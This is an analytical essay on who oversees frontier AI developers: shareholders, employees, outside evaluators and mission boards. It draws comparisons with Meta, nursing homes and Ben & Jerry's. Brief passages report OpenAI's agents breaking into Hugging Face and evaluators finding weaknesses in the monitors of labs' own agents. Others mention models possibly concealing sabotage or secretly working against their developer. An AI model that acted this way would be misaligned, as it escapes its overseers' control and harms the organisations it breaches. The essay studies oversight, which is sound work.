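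Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. Under the SEC's 2020 thresholds, a company can leave out a proposal that won less than 5% after one recent vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* expects the data and climate proposals to qualify again in 2027, but it cites a more lenient version of these thresholds. Both proposals have had two votes below 15%, so Alphabet could apparently leave them out. Amazon's climate proposal had about the same support from outside shareholders but clears the 15% threshold because no founder's votes dilute that support.

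### What the proposals asked for

Most of the AI proposals in the table were requests for a report on data, misinformation or energy. These subjects matter, but none of the proposals called for a company to test for dangerous capabilities, give anyone the power to stop a model, or delay a release. Passing them would therefore have done little for independent safety oversight.

Investors gave less support to the two proposals that would have changed who oversees AI. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board on its own structure without a clear problem and a sensible solution. It adds that they may have worried about overloading Alphabet's audit committee. A request for information seems more likely to win support. A shareholder could, for example, ask a developer to report who can halt training or a release, and whether anyone has tested that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues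 want funders as well as developers to answer such questions publicly. They point out that a developer can describe how it makes these decisions without revealing what its models can do.

The boards mostly replied that they already did enough. All three companies said their existing disclosures were sufficient in response to the climate proposals, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Alphabet said the same about data and misinformation. It opposed the proposal on its audit committee by citing its Risk and Compliance Committee, created eight months before the vote. The new committee was a real change, but it met only once in 2025, and there is no direct evidence that shareholders' concerns prompted its creation.

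Microsoft is a better example of a company responding to shareholders. Some shareholders feared that government agencies were using its technology to abuse human rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate and published the findings, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). The company had not previously studied the issue in this way. The investigation covered products already in use by customers, so it was closer to an audit than to a power to stop a release.

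### The coalition on ethical AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance is a nonprofit that rates large companies on their contribution to society. Since 2022, it has run a coalition of investors who write to technology companies about ethical AI and ask for meetings. The coalition had 32 investors managing $6.9 trillion at the start and 64 managing $11.3 trillion by November 2025. At first, it asked companies only to publish principles for their use of AI. In 2024, it began asking how they apply these principles, who oversees this, and whether they assess the effects on human rights.

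The coalition's early results look impressive, but adoption of AI principles has since slowed. Of the 44 companies that the coalition first approached, 19 published their first AI principles within about a year and a half. Among the 200 companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance tracks, the number with principles rose from 52 in September 2023 to 71 a year later. By January 2026 it had risen only to 77, according to the Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*.

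It is hard to tell how much of this the investors caused. The coalition started approaching companies in September 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. Many companies would then have had to explain their approach to AI to customers, staff and regulators even without pressure from investors. The Alliance reports that the companies it approached were often the ones that published new principles. But the coalition's first goal was to get companies without principles to publish some, and only those companies could publish a first set. A fair test would compare these companies with similar ones that also lacked principles but that the coalition did not approach.

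Some companies told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted them to publish principles or made them do it sooner, so the investors probably sped up some decisions. But talking to the investors was neither necessary nor sufficient for publication. Analog Devices, a chipmaker, and MTN, a South African telecoms company, both published principles in 2025 without having answered the investors. ASML and TSMC, which are essential to making advanced chips, were open to talks, and Uber had kept up an active dialogue, but none of the three had public principles in January 2026.

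The coalition had the least success with the companies that matter most for frontier AI. By late November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies it had approached had responded in some way, and 31 had agreed to meet. Microsoft gave investors access to its chief responsible AI officer. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta did little more than acknowledge the investors' messages, if that. Nvidia and AMD were also unresponsive.

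Founder control could explain why Alphabet and Meta ignored investors while Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, engaged with them, but it does not explain why Amazon and Apple, which also have no controlling founder, did not engage. The size of these companies may be a simpler explanation. The investors manage $11.3 trillion, but they spread it over thousands of companies, and few fund managers would sell their Apple or Amazon shares because the company did not reply to a letter about ethics.

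Published principles have also changed practice less than the counts suggest. The number of companies with a formal structure for overseeing AI, such as an ethics committee, rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024. Yet in January 2026 only 24 of the 200 companies explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had comprehensively assessed how its AI systems affect human rights, and the Alliance considers only Microsoft's investigation close to its standard. Only nine companies published their first principles in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. The coverage is also narrow. In July 2026, World Benchmarking Alliance (2026) found that just one company in the world explicitly mentioned that AI might displace jobs.

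Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked companies in 2023 to make their boards accountable for AI, explain how their AI systems work and manage the risks. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis adopted a policy for 2025 under which it may recommend votes against directors if poor AI oversight has materially harmed shareholders. This policy could influence many funds at once, but it applies only after the harm has occurred, and it covers harm to people who own no shares only if that harm also costs the company money.

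### Roe's explanation for the failure of shareholder pressure

Support has also fallen for social and environmental proposals that don't concern AI. Average support for shareholder proposals at Silicon Valley's 150 largest public companies fell from 20.4% in 2024 to 18.0% in 2025, according to Fenwick's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025). No environmental proposal won a majority at any American company in 2025 or 2026. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that governance proposals still did best.

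BlackRock retreated especially sharply, supporting more than 45% of environmental and social proposals in 2020–21 but only 4% in 2023–24. Roe (2026), in *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed*, argues that politics was the main cause. Advocates had turned to universal owners because they thought the US government was too dysfunctional to act. Roe replies that Congress often did nothing because industries or voters opposed the policy, and that the same opponents could then target the investors.

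Climate policy is his main example. Oil companies and drivers had kept Congress from taxing carbon. When BlackRock began pressing companies to cut emissions, Texas and other oil-producing states threatened it with legal action, and several states moved their pension money elsewhere. In 2023, BlackRock's chief executive wrote that making policy was a job for governments. Texas also led a lawsuit accusing BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of forming a "cartel" to reduce coal production. Vanguard settled in early 2026 for $29.5 million and agreed not to press companies to take any particular course to cut their carbon emissions.

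The timing partly supports Roe. BlackRock became more active during Donald Trump's first presidency and retreated under Joe Biden, so it was not simply following the president's views. A competing explanation is that the proposals got worse. In 2021, the SEC widened what shareholders could ask for, the number of proposals doubled, and many became more prescriptive. Roe accepts that this explains part of the fall in BlackRock's support, but notes that support from all shareholders only halved, while BlackRock's fell by about 90%.

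His theory applies to AI only if regulating AI faces similar opposition. Investors may have room to act if governments have been slow to regulate mainly because legislators can't keep up with the technology. But if developers, their suppliers and politicians who want rapid growth are blocking regulation, they could punish fund managers much as Texas did. The coal lawsuit also makes the antitrust risk to funds less hypothetical, because a fund that asked several AI developers to delay their models together could face a very similar accusation.

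Roe suggests that investors might have done better by seeking modest changes that attracted little attention. Asking companies to publish AI principles fits that description, and the coalition has had most of its success there. But companies may also agree to publish principles because doing so requires little of them. Roe doesn't think failure is inevitable. He says social movements can change public opinion after early defeats and investors could find new allies, but he has seen little sign of either so far.

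BlackRock's retreat cannot explain the AI results by itself. BlackRock holds 2.5% of Alphabet's votes, or about 7% of those cast by shareholders other than Page and Brin. If it opposed the data proposal in 2026, switching its vote would have raised support among those shareholders from 31% to about 38% on the lower estimate. The proposal would also have needed votes from many other large funds.

### Child safety at Meta

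Shareholders can be right about a risk even if they lose votes on it for years. The Straits Times reports that activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion to settle claims by state attorneys general that it had misled the public about the dangers Facebook and Instagram pose to young people. Meta denied the allegations.

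*Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that about $12.7 billion of the $18 billion maximum would go to the states, while the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and payments. A judge had not yet approved the agreement when the article was written. Other reports give a slightly lower maximum, such as $17.1 billion in *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026).

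The $12.7 billion settlement equals about 15% of Meta's 2025 operating profit. Meta would pay it over ten years, so the yearly cost is about 1.5% of that profit. The warnings were therefore financially relevant, but the settlement doesn't prove that heeding them would have made Meta more money. Meta may have earned more from teenagers' extra hours on its apps than the settlement would cost. Warnings that came true are also easier to remember. Shareholders file proposals about dozens of risks each year, and a fair assessment would include the risks that never cost a company anything.

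The attorneys general obtained changes that an advisory vote could not have forced. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor who can speak directly to the attorneys general. The states had sued in 2023, and Meta settled in the second week of the trial. Shareholders' complaints may have helped draw attention to the problem, but a lawsuit with billions of dollars at stake is enough to explain why Meta agreed to the changes.

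The settlement also addresses the fear of losing customers to less careful rivals, because Meta faces the strictest terms only if its rivals act too. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, Meta's default limit drops from two hours to one, and Meta pays more. An AI developer might accept a longer safety delay if its rivals agreed to similar steps. Investors who own shares in several developers could propose such a deal, but they could not sue a developer for refusing it, and the states that sued Vanguard might sue them for proposing it.

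## A say for employees, the public and outside auditors

The largest AI developers mostly ignored investors who wrote to them about ethics. Employees, campaigners and outside evaluators have few or no votes, but they may have more influence because developers need their staff's work, the public's tolerance and someone credible to vouch for their models.

A company can consult people and then ignore what they say. People with a vote have a part in the decision but can be outvoted, while anyone with a veto can block it. AI developers have mostly offered outsiders consultation rather than a vote or a veto.

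### What employees asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to "support an international effort" to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

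thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. A letter that he willingly signed does little to restrain him. The signatories asked a government to act and threatened nothing, so the companies risked very little by agreeing with them. In 2023, by contrast, about 91% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the number of signatories of the 2026 letter at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all frontier developers' employees.

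The letter may still have been useful because each developer fears being the only one to slow down, and it let employees at rival companies see that they wanted the same thing. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees took this approach in another 2026 letter, about military uses of AI. They argued that pressure on each company "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Employees also run less legal risk than the funds that might ask several developers to delay together, because American antitrust law generally lets people petition the government jointly.

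The July letter's effect is unclear. OpenAI had already paused some training because of the Hugging Face breach, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Resignations might have had more effect. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Amodei called for a slower pace in September, after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the danger.

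### What employees risk by speaking out

About two months after the letter, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any intellectual property.

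The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI said in an open letter that they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. OpenAI replied that there had been a further breach of trust and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns, thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, because staff who don't know which conversations are forbidden may avoid all of them. Balesni said that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones.

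Employees' shares can add to this caution. OpenAI used to make departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing their vested shares, which they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024 and apologised, according to CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. A month later, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for whistleblower protections. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that one of them, Jacob Hilton, said OpenAI's contracts had also put employees' vested shares at risk if it fired them "for cause", which included breaching confidentiality.

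Suppose an employee has $3 million in vested shares and believes that giving a warning would create a 5% chance of losing them. The expected cost to the employee is $150,000, while nearly all of the warning's benefit goes to other people. OpenAI promised in 2024 not to cancel vested shares, but an employee it fires can still lose their salary and unvested shares.

The law gives employees only partial protection. In August 2025, Cortese, Hong and Lin argued in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that the United States lacked clear protection for whistleblowers in the AI industry. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk. It covers reports to the authorities and to some people inside the company, so it may not protect an employee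 who talks to a private evaluator.

### Worker seats on German boards

Employees could have formal power instead. German law reserves seats for workers on many companies' supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee the managers. A company cannot abolish those seats by itself. Anthropic's employees, by comparison, hold Class E shares that let them vote only on limited matters.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tested whether workers with board seats push up pay and scare capital away, as investors might fear. It used a German reform of August 1994, which required stock corporations founded before the reform to keep giving a third of their board seats to workers but exempted those founded afterwards. The paper compared older and newer corporations, and allowed for differences due to age by using companies of another legal type that the reform did not affect. Companies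 with worker directors built up more capital. Their wages were no higher relative to what similar workers earned elsewhere, and the seats had no clear effect on profitability.

The study is good evidence against the fear about investment, but it measured financial outcomes, not safety. Workers with a third of the seats are also still a minority. AI researchers often own valuable shares, so they may have more to lose from a delay than German factory workers.

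OpenAI's example suggests that worker seats would improve a board's knowledge more than its independence from a popular chief executive. A director elected by the staff would probably have known that ChatGPT was about to come out, unlike the independent directors. But that director would very likely have opposed dismissing Altman in 2023, since nearly all of the staff did.

### Consulting the public

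In April 2025, OpenAI appointed a commission to advise on how its nonprofit should spend its money on charitable work. OpenAI chose the members, who included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, set a remit that did not cover who should control the company, and could reject the commission's recommendations.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026 and gave everyone six weeks to comment. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the draft forbids the models to resist correction or shutdown, take on goals that nobody gave them, expand their own scope without permission or hide their reasoning from human auditors.

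Public comment can improve a rule, because outsiders may notice a case that its drafters missed. But a company does not have to explain why it rejected a comment. A US government agency that consults the public on a regulation must generally respond to significant objections, and a court can strike down the regulation if it does not. A developer could adopt the practice of responding, though not the court review, by publishing the comments with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

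Civil society campaigns have no formal role, yet one contributed to a bigger change than either consultation seems to have produced. The campaigners who wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control appealed to two attorneys general who could have gone to court. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what a campaign could achieve against Meta or SpaceX, where no charity's assets are at stake.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

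METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, used to warn people against calling it an auditor. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots or research under confidentiality agreements and did not provide "meaningful oversight".

METR now has much more access to Anthropic. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly.

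OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

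| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | OpenAI approves which staff it may freely interview |
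| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That makes it hard to report a problem in confidence. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of an evaluator's team. OpenAI answers that no standards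 for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a reasonable defence of a first pilot, but the arrangement is not what Altman promised.

### The White House accord

There is now a third promise, weaker than the other two. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, such a committee would depend on the founders as much as the existing boards do.

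ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. thezvi thinks this may be true, but points out that OpenAI did not mention the stronger promise made by Altman, its chief executive. A loose industry-wide standard may have given OpenAI an easier test than the one Altman had set.

### Who pays evaluators and who can act on their findings

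METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it access and free use of their models. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. But an evaluator that refuses fees still depends on developers for access, and a developer could respond to a harsh report by ending that access.

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. The two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued publicly that no one with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's criteria, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but its consultants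 still have a reason to please Anthropic as a client.

No evaluator can stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most developers an outsider can only ask, warn or publish. If METR found that a model at Anthropic was concealing sabotage, it could make the finding public, but Anthropic's directors would decide what to do. An evaluator's findings are therefore most useful when they reach someone who can act on them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its main weakness is that it may learn only what executives pass on. Evaluators who reported directly to the committee would make up for that.

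Evaluators can also miss things. The METR and Redwood Research team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered less reliable than people. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Still, METR reports that three-week exercises at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October both found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents.

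### Audits under government authority

Illinois's annual audit law and California's auditor registry give government a role in outside auditing, which developers have so far organised themselves. A developer can let an evaluator's contract lapse, but it cannot cancel an audit that the law requires. Still, an annual audit will usually come too late to affect a particular release, unless the law also requires a check beforehand.

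Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system in which governments would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. A developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by people who misuse its models, and this protection would give it a financial reason to stay. The certifying bodies could also pass safety information between rival developers, which might breach antitrust law if they shared it directly.

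Legal protection would also give investors less reason to worry about harm. If it reduced the developer's share of the harm from 5% to 2% in the earlier example of a safety delay, an investor who owned only AI shares would count $400 million of expected harm instead of $1 billion, and would want a release even more. The certifying bodies would have to be strict enough to make up for this. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which matter because developers could choose between bodies.

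### Comparison with investors

Evaluators have won more cooperation than investors from the most important developers. Google and Meta barely acknowledged letters from the investors' coalition on ethical AI, but both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the risk assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator who applies similar tests at several companies also gives them something more specific to copy than a set of principles. METR published the terms it wanted in October 2026, so outsiders could see where OpenAI's terms fell short a month later.

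These arrangements are not reliable yet. The September promises followed a summer of accidents, and developers may lose interest if the next year is quiet. Investors have the advantage of repeating their requests every year. Evaluators have technical knowledge that most fund managers lack, and some evaluators have no financial stake in what they find.

A common objection is that companies choose participants who will agree with them. Suppose five auditors judge a risky model independently, and each has an even chance of objecting. All five would object only about 3% of the time, so a developer that could consult them all before choosing one would find an auditor who didn't object about 97% of the time.

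The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI chose do not fit this pattern well. Both companies invited METR back after it had published weaknesses in their systems, and thezvi, who criticizes OpenAI's terms, calls all four of OpenAI's evaluators good choices. OpenAI seems to have picked capable evaluators and then restricted what they could see. The objection is stronger for Accenture, which was already a business partner, and for OpenAI's commission on its nonprofit. A public registry of auditors would solve the problem only if someone other than the developer chose the auditor from it.

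## Evidence from other industries on ownership and safety

AI developers have had trusts, safety committees and outside evaluators for only a few years, which is too short to show whether a change of owner makes serious accidents more likely. Economists have looked for such effects in nursing homes, factories and airlines, where deaths and injuries are common enough to count. Foundations and trusts have also controlled ordinary companies for decades. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a similar independent board, which is now the main example in an argument that such overseers can do more harm than good.

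### Deaths, injuries and accidents under different owners

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. Atul Gupta and colleagues studied how patients fared after these firms bought American nursing homes, using records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The homes took in healthier patients after the purchase, so a simple comparison of death rates would be misleading. Instead, the researchers compared patients who went to different homes largely because of where they lived. Short-stay patients in the private equity homes were more likely to die. This method only measures the effect on people whose choice of home depended on distance, so the effect on other patients could differ.

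Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that when private equity firms bought companies listed on the stock market, injury rates at those companies' workplaces fell and stayed lower. But the buyers may have picked companies that were about to become safer anyway. Employers also report the injuries themselves, so the drop could partly reflect underreporting.

A study by Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel suggests why leaving the stock market might improve workplace safety. They found higher injury rates at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Managers just short of a target may speed up work or cut spending on safety. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as a busy period that raised both profits and injuries.

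A shortage of money also seems to affect safety. The economist Nancy Rose found that American airlines with lower profits later had more accidents, especially smaller ones. Her estimates are imprecise because accidents were rare, even over the many years her data covered. Bad management could also have caused both the low profits and the accidents.

The best evidence for broad ownership comes from Alexander Dyck and colleagues, who studied companies in many countries. Companies with more institutional ownership later received better environmental and social ratings, mainly when the investors came from countries with strong social norms on these issues. However, the ratings depend partly on policies and disclosure, which a company can improve without becoming safer.

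Private equity ownership is linked to better safety in factories and worse safety in nursing homes, so knowing that an owner is commercial doesn't help much in predicting safety. A likely explanation is that factories pay for more of the harm they cause. When a worker is injured, the employer pays more for insurance and loses work, which lowers the price a private equity firm can get when it sells the company. A nursing home loses much less when a patient dies, because families find it hard to judge the quality of care in advance and another patient soon takes the bed. In the earlier model of a safety delay, this is a difference in *k*, the fraction of the harm that the company pays for. None of these studies tests that explanation directly. If it is right, AI developers resemble nursing homes more than factories, since they would pay for only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

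The studies by Caskey and Ozel and by Rose point to financial pressure instead. A developer that is short of cash or close to missing a forecast may be more dangerous than one with the same shareholders and plenty of money.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after it went public in 1984 because their shares had extra votes. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought the business in 2000.

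To win the founders over, Unilever accepted an unusual board for its new subsidiary, which Fried and Reiter describe from the original agreements. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats. The other nine directors elected each other, and one of them could be removed only if a majority of the nine requested it.

Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and its brand. It could block any use of the trademark, including a licence, that a majority of directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity, but it could not direct the company's staff or spend most of its money. On the six questions that test independence, the board did very well on appointment and removal but much less well on what it could stop.

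The two sides settled their disputes in private for about two decades. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever then kept the factory open. Relations were often tense, and the independent directors sometimes considered suing.

The open conflict between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever was about Israel. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it occupied in 1967. In July 2020, Ben & Jerry's board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not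 renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

The board and Unilever disagreed about the announcement. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence promising that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that the promise did not reflect its position.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund sold $111 million of shares, less than 0.1% of the company. Zinger sued, as did some shareholders. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor, bought shares and joined Unilever's board.

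The lawsuits and the sales by pension funds are much clearer effects of the board's decision than the fall in Unilever's market value or the departure of its chief executive, which Fried and Reiter also count among the consequences. They say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a very short period, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The ice cream dispute probably caused only part of this loss, because Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the headline of the news article they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. The report they cite for the chief executive's departure mentions a "GSK debacle", meaning his failed bid for part of the drugmaker GSK.

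In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him everything he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. The directors' decision thus made permanent the sales they had said were inconsistent with the company's values, because Zinger now owned a business he had previously run under a licence that might not have been renewed.

Ben & Jerry's board sued and got some concessions. Under the settlement and a later amendment, Unilever agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. It also promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. But Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, saying that Unilever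 had broken the settlement and censored Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza.

### How the owner removed the independent directors

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which listed in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to add a retroactive nine-year limit, which ended the terms of Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. For a time, the board consisted only of Magnum's two appointees.

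The directors challenged this in court and mostly lost. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth in August 2026. He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and some missed payments.

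Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen says the company added the directors improperly and is undermining the mission's independence. A spokesperson replied that the appointments give Ben & Jerry's the governance the merger agreement requires.

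News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture* reports that Magnum alleged in September that Mittal had put friends on the board and steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers call the filing an attempt to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights. Magnum's allegations are still only claims in a lawsuit, but if a court accepted them, they would illustrate one danger of letting directors choose each other.

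In October 2026, the founders of Ben & Jerry's were exploring a plan to separate the brand from Magnum and give Ben & Jerry's employees shares, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Magnum would have to agree, and it says the brand is not for sale.

### Hershey, Novo Nordisk and Danish foundations

Mission bodies control some very successful companies without any such conflict. A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes controls the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its share of the profits to run a school. The people who run the trust choose their own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors do. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and funds medical research and other causes.

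Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school their trust funds, and they would breach it by appointing directors who gave up profit for other goals. One of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's aims is to give the drugmaker a stable basis for its business, which it does largely by keeping control to prevent a takeover. Its charitable aims all depend on dividends. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, may require it to stop a profitable project.

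Interests are not perfectly aligned even at Hershey. Fried and Reiter cite a study by Klick and Sitkoff that found agency costs there, meaning losses to the owners when the people in control follow their own preferences.

Foundations control many Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen and colleagues have found that such companies tend to survive longer than others and perform about as well financially. Founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already doing well, so foundation control may not fully explain these results. Still, the findings count against the idea that a company needs profit-seeking owners in control to prosper.

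Evidence from foundation-owned companies is less informative about safety. A foundation that relies on dividends for income has good reason to avoid a scandal that would ruin the company in ten years, but no financial reason to prevent harm that the company will never pay for. The OpenAI Foundation has much the same financial interest as Hershey's trust, despite its different mission.

### The argument that unaccountable overseers backfire

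Fried and Reiter's general argument has four steps:

1. A mission such as benefiting humanity is open-ended. A company can tie directors' pay to profit, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to do the same.
2. Overseers who choose their own successors, and whom investors cannot dismiss, answer to nobody.
3. Without incentives or accountability, overseers may do too little and give in to investors, which is what most critics fear. They may also do too much, harming investors and setting back their own mission.
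4. Directors who answered to people with money at stake would probably not have caused such a crisis. Letting a supermajority of investors dismiss the overseers, as Anthropic's override clause may allow, therefore reduces the danger.

The first step is right about pay but leaves out other ways of holding overseers to account. For example, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging overseers on how they made their decisions, which does not require measuring benefit to humanity.

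The second step fits Ben & Jerry's less well than it did when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026. They class the company's board as fully insulated from investors, but the owner removed the independent directors by rewriting the bylaws, and in August the judge ruled that the directors could not sue on the company's behalf over removals. Fried and Reiter anticipated this objection, replying that the removal's legality was in dispute and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. This is a fair reply about how the directors behaved, but one of the paper's two examples still had weaker protection than it seemed to have.

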